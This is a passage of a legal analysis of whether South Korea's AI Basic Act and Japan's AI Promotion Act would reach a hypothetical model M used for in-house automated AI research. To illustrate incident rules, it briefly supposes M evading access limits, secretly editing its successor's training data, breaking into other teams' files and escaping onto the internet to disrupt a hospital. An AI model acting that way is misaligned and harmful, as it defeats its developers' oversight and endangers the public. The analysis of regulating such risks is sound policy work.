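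The agents' experiments mostly shouldn't count toward the threshold. If M trains 500 small models to compare ways of mixing data, each has its own total, and the successor learns nothing directly from their computation. The operations M uses to write code or read logs shouldn't count either, because they are part of using M. A developer could therefore use more computation on automated research than on the final training run without moving any model closer to the threshold.

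The word "cumulative" may matter most if the developer makes the successor by training M further, because the successor would then start with M's 1.2 × 10^26 operations, already above the threshold. If the developer trained the successor from scratch, the count would start at zero, even though M had designed the experiments and written the data.

### What the developer must do

Article 32 requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, to set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and to submit the results to the minister. Park writes that the details are left to a notice and guidelines from MSIT, which published its safety guideline on the day the Act took effect. Eichen describes the details in enough depth to show most of what M's developer would have to do.

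The developer would begin by looking for risks, including errors, bias, security weaknesses, possible misuse and "systemic" risks that could spread widely. It would draw on published research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave. A red-team test of M might check whether it tries to get around limits on its access to the cluster. Under the guideline, none of this depends on having customers. The developer would document the findings and update them every quarter.

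A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. The group should include people from several disciplines. Independent assessment could be a real change for the laboratory, where the researchers who know M best also want to keep using it. A very small laboratory might struggle to find anyone independent.

The developer next ranks the risks by severity and likelihood and chooses a measure to address each one. More serious risks need approval at a higher level. If the assessors found that M could edit its successor's training data without anyone noticing, the developer might require a second person to approve each change. It would then repeat the assessment to see whether the measure had worked.

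The risk management system requires a dedicated response team, written procedures and training for everyone who works on the system. The developer defines what counts as a safety incident and watches for early signs of one. When an incident occurs, it reports to MSIT in stages:

- within 24 hours of learning of it, a first notification;
- within seven days, a report on the initial response;
- within 15 days, a report on how it resolved the incident.

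The Korean rules list loss of control as an example of an incident, along with major malfunctions, harmful outputs and leaks of personal data. They are unusually direct on this subject, which China has so far left to soft law. However, an incident must have a significant impact on life, safety, basic rights or public safety. If M broke into another team's files and a researcher stopped it within an hour, the only damage might be a ruined experiment. The developer probably would not have to report this, but should treat it as an early warning. If M escaped onto the internet and disrupted a hospital's computers, the 24 hours would start as soon as the developer knew.

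Finally, the developer must file documents on its safety measures with MSIT within three months of determining whether its system meets the conditions. It must file again within one month if a modification increases the risk or if it discovers new risks. The one-month deadline could often apply in automated AI research, where a developer may give a model new tools or more independence every few weeks.

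The duty falls on the company that trained the model, not on one that only uses it to offer a service. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model can become responsible. Eichen's examples include changing the architecture, fine-tuning a model in a way that alters its scope or risks, and "retaining" (probably a slip for "retraining") at least a third of the parameters. A Korean laboratory too small to train a model with 10^26 operations might therefore come within the rules by downloading a foreign model above that threshold and turning it into a research agent.

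### What is due before release, and what is binding?

None of these steps depends on a public launch. The phrase "throughout the entire AI lifecycle" includes development, and the three-month period starts when the developer determines that its model meets the conditions. If M's developer determined this on the first day of in-house research, the filing would be due halfway through the six months, while M was still working on its successor. However, Eichen mentions no deadline for this determination. The developer can work out M's compute before training begins, but it could take a long time to decide whether M's potential effects were "broad and serious".

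The steps do not all have the same legal force.

| Step | When it would apply to M | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks | From development onwards | The Act |
| Set up a system for safety accidents | While M is in-house, before any accident | The Act |
| Submit the results to the minister | The Act sets no date and does not mention release | The Act |
| Use independent assessors and update findings quarterly | From the first assessment | MSIT's guidance |
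| File within three months | From the determination that M qualifies | MSIT's guidance |
| Report incidents within 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days | Whenever an incident occurs | MSIT's guidance |

The guidelines are interpretive and not legally binding, but the decree is law and sets out who has the duty. Eichen incorrectly describes both as interpretive and non-binding. A developer that missed the 24-hour deadline would have departed from guidance, while one that never assessed M's risks would have broken the Act, if the Act applied to it.

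A ministerial notice could change this. Article 32 requires the minister to issue one on how to carry out the duty and submit the results. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft from before the Act took effect, and a proposed notice was still open for comment on 24 August 2026. In its comments, the software industry association BSA (2026) asked MSIT to postpone the notice until the Act had been revised. Such a notice would probably bind developers, because the Act itself calls for it. The wording of Article 34, on high-impact AI, supports this reading, since it says the minister may *recommend* that operators follow the details in a notice, while Article 32 does not limit the minister to a recommendation. Developers would find the reporting deadlines much harder to ignore if MSIT put them into a final notice.

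### A small fine, and only after an order

MSIT may investigate if it learns of an actual or possible breach of Article 32, or receives a report or complaint about one. If it finds a breach, Article 40 lets the minister order the operator to stop or correct it. For M, a correction order could require the developer to do the missing risk assessment. It is less clear that MSIT could make the developer stop using M until then, because the breach would be the failure to assess M, not the research itself.

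Failing to carry out the safety duty does not lead directly to a fine, but according to DLA Piper, the operator can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000 by Park's conversion) if it disobeys the order. An operator that doesn't tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI can face the same maximum fine without any prior order. Either fine is trivial for a company that can train a model of M's size, so the order and the publicity around it would matter more than the money.

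MSIT has also announced an enforcement grace period of at least one year, which should last until at least 22 January 2027. Accounts of what it covers differ. The September 2025 plan suspended only fines and still allowed investigations and corrective orders. Eichen also writes that MSIT can still issue orders. According to Shin & Kim, the grace period covers both investigations and corrective orders, and MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, similarly describes investigations as generally deferred.

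These accounts are compatible. MSIT still has its powers under the Act despite its announcement, but it normally investigates before issuing an order, and it has said it will rarely investigate. The duty has applied since January 2026, but a developer that ignored it for M would have faced little risk of enforcement by MSIT in the first year unless someone was seriously hurt.

### Is compute a sensible test?

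*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, by the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that the amount of compute does not reliably predict risk, and calls for the National Assembly to remove the compute criterion from Article 32. ITIF would have South Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish the results. Oversight would then depend on how systems perform in practice, so a small model that gives dangerous medical advice could receive attention while a huge but harmless one could be left alone.

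This argument is strong for products, but a rule based on it would not cover M, which nobody deploys outside the company. An advantage of using compute is that a developer knows the amount before training and does not have to wait for an accident. The decree also addresses part of the criticism by exempting models that pose no serious risk, however large they are.

The condition on risk can remove a harmless model from the duty, but it cannot add a dangerous one that is below the threshold, such as a version of M whose training stopped just short of it. The condition also removes some of the certainty that made a compute threshold attractive, because the developer has to make a judgement that the ministry may dispute.

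Park, who sits on the presidential council on AI strategy, raises a different problem. The threshold does not count the computation a model uses while working on a task, and models increasingly get better results by using more of it. A smaller model that considers a hundred solutions before choosing one may do better research than M does when it answers at once. But this computation varies from task to task, so if the threshold counted it, a company could not give a single lasting answer about whether a model was above the threshold. A regulator could instead test what a model can do when given ample time, but that requires agreed tests and access to the model.

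MSIT took the 10^26 figure from a US national security memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily, and chose it over the EU's 10^25, which would have covered more models. Park thinks the figure needs to be reconsidered and the safety guideline's broad obligations should be clearer. The council has told MSIT to prepare amendments to the Act, but the items Park lists concern users, the division of duties between companies and the labelling of AI content, not the compute threshold.

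## Does South Korea's AI Basic Act apply to a model that is developed but never provided?

M could meet all three conditions for high-performance AI and still fall outside the safety duty in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, because the duty binds only AI business operators. Whether M's developer is an AI business operator depends on the meaning of the verb 제공하다 ("to provide"). The laboratory has never supplied AI to anyone, so it is almost certainly not one. The firm sells a chatbot, and the Act can be read two ways in its case. MSIT does not appear to have publicly chosen between them.

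### Who is an AI business operator?

Article 2 defines an AI business operator (인공지능사업자) as a company, organisation, individual or state body that does business related to the AI industry and belongs to one of two classes. The Korean wording below follows MSIT's guideline on the responsibilities of operators of high-impact AI (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*).

| Class | Korean wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|
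| AI developer (인공지능개발사업자) | 인공지능을 개발하여 제공하는 자 | A person that develops AI and provides it |
| AI-using business operator (인공지능이용사업자) | 인공지능개발사업자가 제공한 인공지능을 이용하여 인공지능제품 또는 인공지능서비스를 제공하는 자 | A person that uses AI provided by an AI developer to provide AI products or AI services |

The form 개발하여 joins "develop" to "provide", so a company must do both to be an "AI developer" under the Act. A company that only develops AI doesn't qualify. Using M for research also doesn't make its developer an AI-using business operator, because nobody else provided M and the developer doesn't supply a product or service to anyone through the research.

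Much depends on one Korean verb, which English versions can obscure by translating it in two ways. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes businesses that "develop and provide" AI systems and others that "offer" products or services, but the Korean uses the same verb for both classes.

The definition does not specify who must receive the AI or require payment, so a single recipient could be enough, unlike under China's Interim Measures. If M's developer gave accounts to ten university researchers, or let a sister company's programmers use M, it would struggle to deny that it had provided M. Publishing M's weights would probably also count, because the Korean definition of a developer refers to providing AI, not to running a service.

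The company is probably not "providing" M when its own researchers use it. The Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and this definition does not expressly exclude employees. But employees act for the company, so it would in effect be providing M to itself. If that counted, every company that built an internal AI tool would be an operator, and the word "provide" would exclude almost nobody.

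Hiring a contractor to train M would not necessarily take the firm outside the definition. According to Eichen, a company that outsources development may count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. The contractor might also be an operator, since it would have developed M and handed it to another company.

### No research exemption, and no mention of release

Article 4, which sets the Act's scope, excludes defence and national security but has no general exemption for research and development or in-house use. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of the Act's articles (2026) includes provisions on supporting research institutes, but none of its headings refers to a research exemption.

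Unlike China's Interim Measures, South Korea's Act has no express carve-out for M. M is exempt only if its developer is not an operator, or if the duty does not extend to models an operator keeps to itself. Both points depend on interpretation, so MSIT has more room than the CAC to read its rules broadly without a change in the law.

Article 4 also extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as Shin & Kim explain in a newsletter on the content industry. This condition matters because the few models known or estimated to be above the compute threshold are American. A Californian firm that sells its chatbot in Seoul is an operator for the chatbot. To apply the Act to that firm's in-house use of M in California, MSIT would have to argue that the research affects Korean users because M helps to shape the next version of the chatbot, which is a remote effect.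 A developer in Seoul could not object that the effect on Korea is too remote, because its research takes place there.

Article 32 does not mention release, and it has no condition that an operator provide AI or intend to provide it. Articles 31 and 34, which MSIT's guideline reproduces, do have such conditions. The transparency duty in Article 31 applies where an operator intends to provide (제공하려는 경우) a product or service that uses generative or high-impact AI. The duties in Article 34 apply where an operator provides (제공하는 경우) high-impact AI or a product or service that uses it.

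### Two readings of the safety duty

On a *model-by-model reading*, a developer has the duty only for models it has provided to someone:

1. Article 32 binds only AI business operators.
2. A developer becomes an operator by developing AI and providing it.
3. It is an operator only with regard to the AI it has provided.
4. The firm has not provided M.
5. Article 32 therefore does not apply to M.

A *firm-by-firm reading* rejects the third of these premises:

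1. Article 32 binds only AI business operators.
2. The firm has developed a chatbot and provides it, so the firm is an operator.
3. Article 32 covers an operator's systems above the threshold, whether or not the operator has provided them.
4. M is above the threshold and meets the other two conditions in the decree.
5. Article 32 therefore applies to M, released or not.

The laboratory is outside on both readings, since it has never provided any AI and so is not an operator at all.

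| | M at the laboratory | M at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model-by-model reading | Outside | Outside |
| Firm-by-firm reading | Outside | Covered, if M meets the conditions on technology and risk |

The neighbouring articles favour the firm-by-firm reading. The legislature made providing a condition in Articles 31 and 34 but not in Article 32, which is in the same chapter. The Article 32 duty also covers the system's whole life cycle, and it would miss the development stage if it began only when the operator provided the model.

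A supporter of the model-by-model reading could reply that a developer planning a launch already counts as a provider. This would solve the timing problem for a future product, but not for a model the developer never means to release. It also fits the text poorly, because Article 31 uses a verb form that expresses intention and the definition of a developer does not.

There are better arguments for the model-by-model reading. It seems arbitrary for M to need a risk assessment just because its developer provides an unrelated chatbot. The legislature may also have left providing out of Article 32 because the definition of an operator already includes it. The law firm Shin & Kim seems to assume this in its Korean overview of the Act, which describes the rules as applying when an operator *provides* high-impact, generative or high-performance AI. But this is one line in a summary that does not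 discuss models kept in-house.

The firm-by-firm reading is closer to the words of Article 32, and the arguments against it are mainly about whether its results make sense. A court could still prefer the model-by-model reading, especially if MSIT tried to penalise a company that had received no warning. The firm would take a risk by assuming that M was exempt.

### When the successor leaves the laboratory

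The laboratory's legal position could change even if it keeps using M in the same way. If it launches the successor in the seventh month but keeps M for further research, it has both developed and provided AI, so it is an operator. On the model-by-model reading, only the successor needs a safety assessment, and only if it meets the three conditions. On the firm-by-firm reading, M needs one too, although the laboratory had no such duty while doing the same work with M for the first six months.

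The same problem would arise if the firm tried to avoid the Act by moving M into a subsidiary that has no products. The subsidiary would stay outside the Act while it only did research, but once it delivered the successor to its parent, it would have provided AI to another company. The definition contains no exception for corporate groups.

The developer does not provide M by launching the successor. According to Shin & Kim's summary of MSIT's transparency guideline, a film company that puts AI-generated effects into a film is a user of AI, not an operator. Cinema-goers receive the film, not the AI system that made the effects. Similarly, the successor's customers receive a model that M helped to build, but they cannot use M. The comparison is imperfect because the film company uses someone else's AI, while M's developer made its own.

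### What the risk condition can still exclude

Even on the firm-by-firm reading, the firm could argue that M does not meet the decree's third condition, a level of risk that could have broad and serious effects. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025) summarises MSIT's September 2025 draft notice. The notice defined risk as the possibility that the *use* of a system could infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and counted only technically foreseeable cases.

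In-house research is a use of M, so M would not have to be released to meet this definition. But the firm would have a good argument that M falls outside the definition if M could only tune training code on an isolated cluster.

The condition could therefore partly serve as a research exemption, applied one model at a time. It does not affect the laboratory, which has no duty even if M is dangerous.

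### Internal use in MSIT's guidelines

MSIT has addressed internal use in two contexts, but not in connection with the safety duty. One context is transparency. According to Shin & Kim's overview, operators that use AI only for their own internal work do not have to notify users or label output. Bae, Kim & Lee list this exemption in the draft transparency guideline but mention no equivalent in the draft guideline on high-performance AI.

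The exemption supports the firm-by-firm reading because it assumes that a company can be an operator with regard to AI that it uses only internally. Otherwise there would be nothing to exempt. MSIT also evidently could exempt internal use when it wanted to. However, officials often add exemptions just to reassure companies, and the Bae, Kim & Lee summary covers drafts, not the final texts.

The other passage concerns who counts as an AI-using business operator. Eichen reports that the decree and guidelines exclude "internal use for experimentation, testing or reference purposes" from that class. This wording fits a company that is trying out an AI system, or whose staff look something up with it. It does not naturally describe six months in which M writes training code that goes straight into the next model, even though M also runs experiments.

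| What the developer does with M | Within "experimentation, testing or reference"? |
|---|---|
| Tests M for two weeks to see whether it can write reliable code | Yes |
| Lets a researcher ask M for a summary of earlier work | Probably, as reference |
| Compares M with an older model on past research problems | Yes |
| Has M run experiments that decide how to train the successor | Doubtful, because M is now a working tool |
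| Trains the successor on data that M produced | Probably not |

The exclusion concerns companies that use AI from a developer, and Eichen reports no similar exclusion for developers themselves. MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI confirms that one company can be both a developer and an AI-using operator. So even if the firm no longer counted as an AI-using operator, it would still be a developer because of its chatbot.

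Lawyers' advice about ordinary office use has the same limit. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, Lee Kwang-wook (2026) writes that a company does not become an AI-using operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with generative AI. Lee contrasts this with a shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. Both companies use someone else's model, and neither has trained one with 10^26 operations.

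MSIT's safety guideline would be the natural place to look for an answer because, according to Digital Policy Alert, it covers which entities are responsible. But the guideline is only a reference document, so it could show the firm how MSIT interprets Article 32 but not make the laboratory an operator if the Act does not.

### The lender that provides loans, not AI

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave a more familiar example of the same problem at a seminar on AI law in Seoul on 16 November 2026, which Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* for ZDNet Korea. Kang described a financial company that builds its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. The company could argue that it provides its customers with loans, and that the AI is only an internal tool. It would then be neither an AI developer nor an AI-using business operator.

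If this argument succeeded, the lender might not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang pointed out that people need to know this before they can challenge a decision or seek a remedy. The result would also be strange, because the Act lists loan assessment among the uses that can make a system high-impact, yet nobody would have the extra duties for this one that the legislature created for high-impact systems.

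Kang proposed clarifying who counts as an operator and what their duties are, so that companies could not interpret the Act as exempting internal AI. Kang did not claim that this interpretation is correct. Kang also advised companies not to delay risk management while the law is unclear, and to check for risks from the planning and development stages instead of only just before a launch.

Shin & Kim's overview appears to reach the opposite result. In its example, a company that develops its own generative AI and provides a loan-screening service is both a developer and an AI-using operator. The two views may be compatible, because a company that sells screening to banks clearly provides something based on AI, while a bank that screens its own applicants may not. If Shin & Kim meant such a bank, they were counting a loan decision as an AI service, which Kang's lender would dispute.

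M's developer has a stronger argument than the lender that it is not an operator. The lender's system affects people outside the company every day, and Article 34 mentions services that *use* high-impact AI, which could describe a loan. M has no applicants or customers, and its research is not part of a service. MSIT could therefore accept that the lender is an operator without changing the position of M's developer.

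Business representatives have objected that AI used only inside a company comes under the same regulation as AI services for customers. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reported the objection on 29 October 2026, along with 19 rule changes proposed by the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby. The federation apparently did not think its members could rely on the word "provide" to exclude internal AI. This is weak evidence of what the law means, because a lobby that wants an exemption has reason to describe the existing rules as broad. But it does show that companies and lawyers have not settled on the view that internal AI is outside the Act.

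### Would any amendment settle the question?

The amendments adopted so far do not address models that are developed but never provided. Changes in force since 21 July 2026 require public bodies to give AI products priority consideration and provide support for groups that have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported in October that a further amendment requires organisations to share training data from government-funded projects through a national platform.

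Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills to amend the Act that were introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. By 7 August, seven were before the National Assembly's science and ICT committee. Four of the proposals are relevant to in-house use.

| Bill | Proposal | Possible effect on M |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won and others, 3 August | The state could designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety | Could cover M before release, depending on who has the duties |
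| Kim Hyun and others, 25 June | Operators would set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems | Would suit M's work, but refers to operators |
| Chae Hyun-il and others, 21 July | Public bodies using AI would need security reviews and access controls | Could cover M at a public research institute |
| Jeon Jong-deok and others | High-impact AI would include systems that strongly influence job placement, task allocation and personnel management | None, unless M managed staff |

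Kim Sung-won's bill comes closest to M's situation because it would let the state designate models based on how dangerous they are. A version of M that never refuses a request and can find security holes might qualify even if only a few researchers have access to it. The bill's supporters argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks a separate system for managing high-risk models and cyber threats. They seem to give little weight to Article 32, perhaps because it leaves the assessment to the developer, whereas under the bill the state would choose the models.

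Even this bill might not cover the laboratory. If it allows the state to designate any model but places the resulting duties on AI business operators, the laboratory would have no duties even if its model were designated. If it places them on whoever develops or possesses the model, the duties would apply to a designated model even if it were never provided. Ahn's report does not specify which approach the bill takes.

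Jeon's bill is based on the assumption that the Act can cover internal AI, since employers normally use personnel software in-house. Unless the definition also changed, an employer that had built its own system could use the lender's argument and claim that it provides jobs rather than AI.

On 6 November 2026 the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy adopted principles for future AI legislation. Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026) reports that members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the principles, the government is to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or its decrees, before proposing a new law if the existing one can deal with the problem. Defence and national security are an exception and may get their own law, since the Act does not apply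 to them.

The council also wants company regulation to focus on clarifying existing standards instead of adding duties. This makes an answer to Kang's question more likely, but that answer could either confirm that the firm must assess M or give the federation the exemption it wants for internal AI. The council left room for faster legislation if misuse of AI poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. It also created a task force on superintelligence, which is due to identify ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027.

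None of the bills that Ahn describes is reported to change the definition of an operator. A short amendment could settle the matter, for example by stating whether a developer's own use counts as providing, or by applying Article 32 to anyone who develops a system above the threshold. MSIT could settle the firm's position sooner by stating in its notice or safety guideline whether the duty covers models that an operator keeps in-house. Covering the laboratory would almost certainly require the National Assembly to amend the Act, because the requirement that an operator provide AI is in the Act itself.

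## What does Japan's AI Promotion Act ask of those who develop AI?

Japan's AI Promotion Act covers both the laboratory and the firm from the first day of research, but it requires very little of either, and a developer that ignores it faces no fine. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not cover the laboratory, because the laboratory never provides AI to anyone.

### A law about research and development

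The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Its full name begins with the promotion of research and development, and most of its 28 articles concern what the state will do to support AI. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), defines AI-related technology as technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, along with related information-processing systems. M fits this definition, and so would a student's small image classifier. The definition, in Article 2, has no compute threshold and covers technology whether or not anyone outside the developer uses it.

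The Act therefore is not limited to AI services offered to the public, and it does not exempt research. Researchers have little need for an exemption, because the Act requires no licence, filing, safety test or risk assessment.

Article 3 sets out the basic principles. One is to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make the industry more competitive. Another treats every phase from basic research to everyday use as closely connected. The fourth paragraph, which comes closest to addressing safety, states that AI research or use with wrong purposes or inappropriate methods could lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It also calls for transparency "in the process of research and development".

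That principle applies to M's six months of in-house work, but it does not specify who must disclose what to whom. The developer could not use it to determine whether to tell the government that M had written half of its successor's training code.

### Does the laboratory have a weaker duty than the firm?

Two articles address developers directly.

| | Article 6 | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Universities, public research corporations and "other institutes" that research and develop AI | Anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business |
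| General aim | Do research, spread the results and train experts | Use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries |
| Government measures | Endeavour to cooperate | Must cooperate |

Article 7 covers people who intend to develop *or* provide products or services, whereas the Korean definition of a developer requires both. A company is therefore covered while it is still building its first product. The article also covers those who intend to use AI in their business activities, which includes in-house use. The South Korean lender that screens applicants with its own AI would therefore be covered in Japan, even if it argued that it provides only loans.

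The firm comes under Article 7 because of its chatbot, and its use of M to build the next model should count too. The laboratory's position depends on its plans. If it hopes to sell a later model, it intends to develop a product. If it never plans to sell anything, the government could still argue that research is its business, and the laboratory could answer that it is a research institute under Article 6. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm newsletter, says that in substance only Article 7 addresses companies. That is true of most companies, but the term "other institutes" in Article 6 is broad enough to include a company that only does research.

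Article 6 only requires the laboratory to try to cooperate, so a modest effort might be enough, while the other article gives the firm a legal duty to cooperate. The government's Japanese summary of the Act says 協力しなければならない, "must cooperate". White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* describes the firm's duty as one to "comply" with government policies, which is too strong. The Act doesn't define cooperation, and a firm can cooperate with a survey without answering every question.

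Suppose officials ask the firm for M's training compute, the number of experiments M runs without human approval, and records of any attempt by M to get around its restrictions. The firm could send a two-page summary, withhold the records as trade secrets and say it had cooperated. The Act sets no deadline or standard that officials could use to show otherwise.

Article 6 also encourages institutes to spread their research results. This does not oblige the laboratory to release M, because the article refers to results and only requires institutes to try to spread them.

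### What can the government ask about M?

Under Article 13, the government is to issue non-binding guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. Article 16 is the government's main basis for looking into what a developer does. The government is to collect information on trends in AI research and use, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and carry out other studies that help to promote AI. It then gives guidance, advice or information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

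The analysis of cases can include harm from research as well as from a product, but only if someone's rights have already been infringed through a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. Under that wording, events during M's six months would probably be classified as follows.

| Event | A case for analysis under Article 16? |
|---|---|
| The developer trains M on stolen medical records | Yes, because the research itself infringes people's rights |
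| M escapes onto the internet and disrupts a hospital | Yes, if the developer's methods were inappropriate |
| M alters another team's training run | Probably not, because only the developer suffers |
| M passes a hidden fault to its successor | Not until the successor harms someone |

The last two events are typical of what worries people about automated AI research. The government could still learn about them through its other tasks under Article 16, which do not depend on harm. For example, it could survey every large developer on how much of its research is done by AI. Detailed questions to one laboratory about one model would be harder to present as a study of "trends", although the reference to other studies might cover them.

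Article 16 gives the government no power to demand documents, enter premises or question staff, whatever the subject. Article 25(2) also lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask anyone for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary" for its work. The Headquarters can only make a request, though one would be harder to ignore than a questionnaire because the prime minister chairs the body and every cabinet minister belongs to it.

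If the developer refuses, the government can ask again or offer advice. It cannot fine the developer or order it to stop using M. The phrase "other necessary measures" is vague, but it would be a weak basis for such an order in a law that otherwise provides for advice and information.

Officials preparing the law also discussed publishing the names of offending companies, but the Act contains no procedure for doing so. The English half of Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* misleadingly lists "announcement" to business operators among the government's tools, where the Japanese half has 情報提供, "provision of information". The Act does not prevent a minister from criticising a company at a press conference, and one did so within months.

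### Why the government chose cooperation

According to the same outline, Japan passed the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many of its citizens were worried about AI. The government aimed to make Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI by promoting innovation and reducing risks at the same time. It relied on existing criminal law and industry-specific laws to deal with serious harm.

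The Act's design came from an expert group that met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. The AI Strategy Council's *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), a summary of the group's interim report, recommends combining laws and guidelines. The state would investigate and give advice, and businesses would cooperate. The group also recommended that the government keep studying the legal framework after these first steps, so it did not treat a law without penalties as final.

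Critics reply that without sanctions for failing to cooperate, the government can't be sure of getting the information it needs. This problem is worse for a model used only for in-house research than for a public service, because officials have few other sources of information about it, and a developer that has found something alarming has the strongest reason to disclose little.

Existing laws are not much of a substitute at the development stage. In October 2026, a government working group began to review the Act. At its first meeting, one participant pointed out that industry-specific laws regulate situations close to the use of AI, so no rules covered a model's development or experimental stage. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the minutes, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), they do not name the speakers. Another participant said that voluntary information-gathering under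 Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law.

Others at the meeting, wary of new duties, warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them, and that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would mainly burden Japanese companies. Both objections concern how to draft a duty, and neither shows that voluntary cooperation produces enough information.

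### Grok and the companies that did not cooperate

The best-known case so far concerns a public product, Grok, an AI service that people were using to create fake sexual images of real people. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve it immediately. Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said that the company had not responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that guidance based on the AI law might follow if nothing improved.

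The request therefore seems to have been a step before formal guidance under Article 16. The images fit the article well because they had already harmed identifiable people. The case also shows that the government will approach a foreign company under this law, and that publicity can partly substitute for a formal power to name companies. Neither would help much with M, since the public might not know it exists.

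The government has also carried out surveys under Article 16, and the working group acknowledged in a draft outline of 18 November 2026 that some companies did not cooperate, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The outline does not identify the companies or the surveys. This is the critics' strongest evidence because it comes from the government's own review, but it doesn't show how common refusals were or whether the missing answers mattered.

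No publicly reported use of Article 16 up to early December 2026 concerned an unreleased model, though one of the unidentified surveys may have included questions about in-house systems.

### From a promotion plan to a review of the law

Article 18 requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan, which sets policy for the state and places no duties on developers. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a Cabinet Office discussion paper on revising the plan, quotes passages that describe AI as central to investment in growth and crisis management, and that call for innovation and responses to risk to go together. The first plan does not appear to have proposed binding duties for developers of frontier models.

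The cabinet replaced the first basic plan after less than seven months. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), adopted on 14 July, commits the government to use Article 16 in a "more agile manner" and, because of risks from highly capable frontier AI, to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act itself.

The second plan mentions automated AI research in a single phrase. It says the practical use of AI coding has made "AI creating AI" possible, and lists this among recent advances. The risks it describes include chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility, job losses and autonomous cyberattacks, but not models that help build their successors. China's Framework 3.0, published two months later, treated the same trend as a reason for vigilance.

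Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no date and does not mention frontier models, but it was enough to support the working group's review in October and November 2026.

### Would the planned amendment cover M?

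The working group's first draft, of 11 November, proposed binding rules only for AI above a certain capability level, and only for specific risks. It left open how to regulate the research, development and service stages. At the same meeting, the group heard from six companies. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company provides its AI. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Under Google's approach, M's developer would have no duties for M while it stayed in-house. Anthropic's approach could cover M if the risk reports had to include unreleased models.

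The outline of 18 November is closer to Google's position. It states that regulating AI development or use in itself is not appropriate. The new duties would fall on "AI service providers", those who provide information-processing services that use AI. The duties would apply only if the provider's AI could play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with chemical or nuclear material, and people in Japan used it to some extent. The outline gives no figure for either condition.

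Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders, but only a provider that ignored an order or a demand for a report would face penalties. The state could also act when serious harm was threatened but had not yet happened, which would remove one of Article 16's weaknesses.

| | Act in force | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
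|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Research institutes, and businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of highly capable AI services used in Japan |
| Main duty | Cooperate, or try to | Take safety measures and report serious harm |
| Penalty | None | For ignoring demands for reports or orders |
| M at the firm | Covered | Probably not covered |
| M at the laboratory | Covered | Not covered |

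The amendment would thus add a trigger the law currently lacks. As in South Korea, the firm's position is slightly uncertain because of its chatbot. But the outline limits the duties to providers of sufficiently capable AI, so if the chatbot's older model is below the threshold, the firm is not such a provider, however capable M is.

Later reports describe the planned bill in different terms. According to the news agency Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the outline the government presented on 27 November would oblige "providers of advanced AI services" to take measures against cyberattacks. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Kyodo news agency, instead refers to companies that develop and operate high-performance AI. M's developer does both, even at the laboratory, so a bill worded that way could cover it. But the Chinese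 wording is a second-hand translation, so the working group's own definition of a service provider is a better guide to whom the bill would cover.

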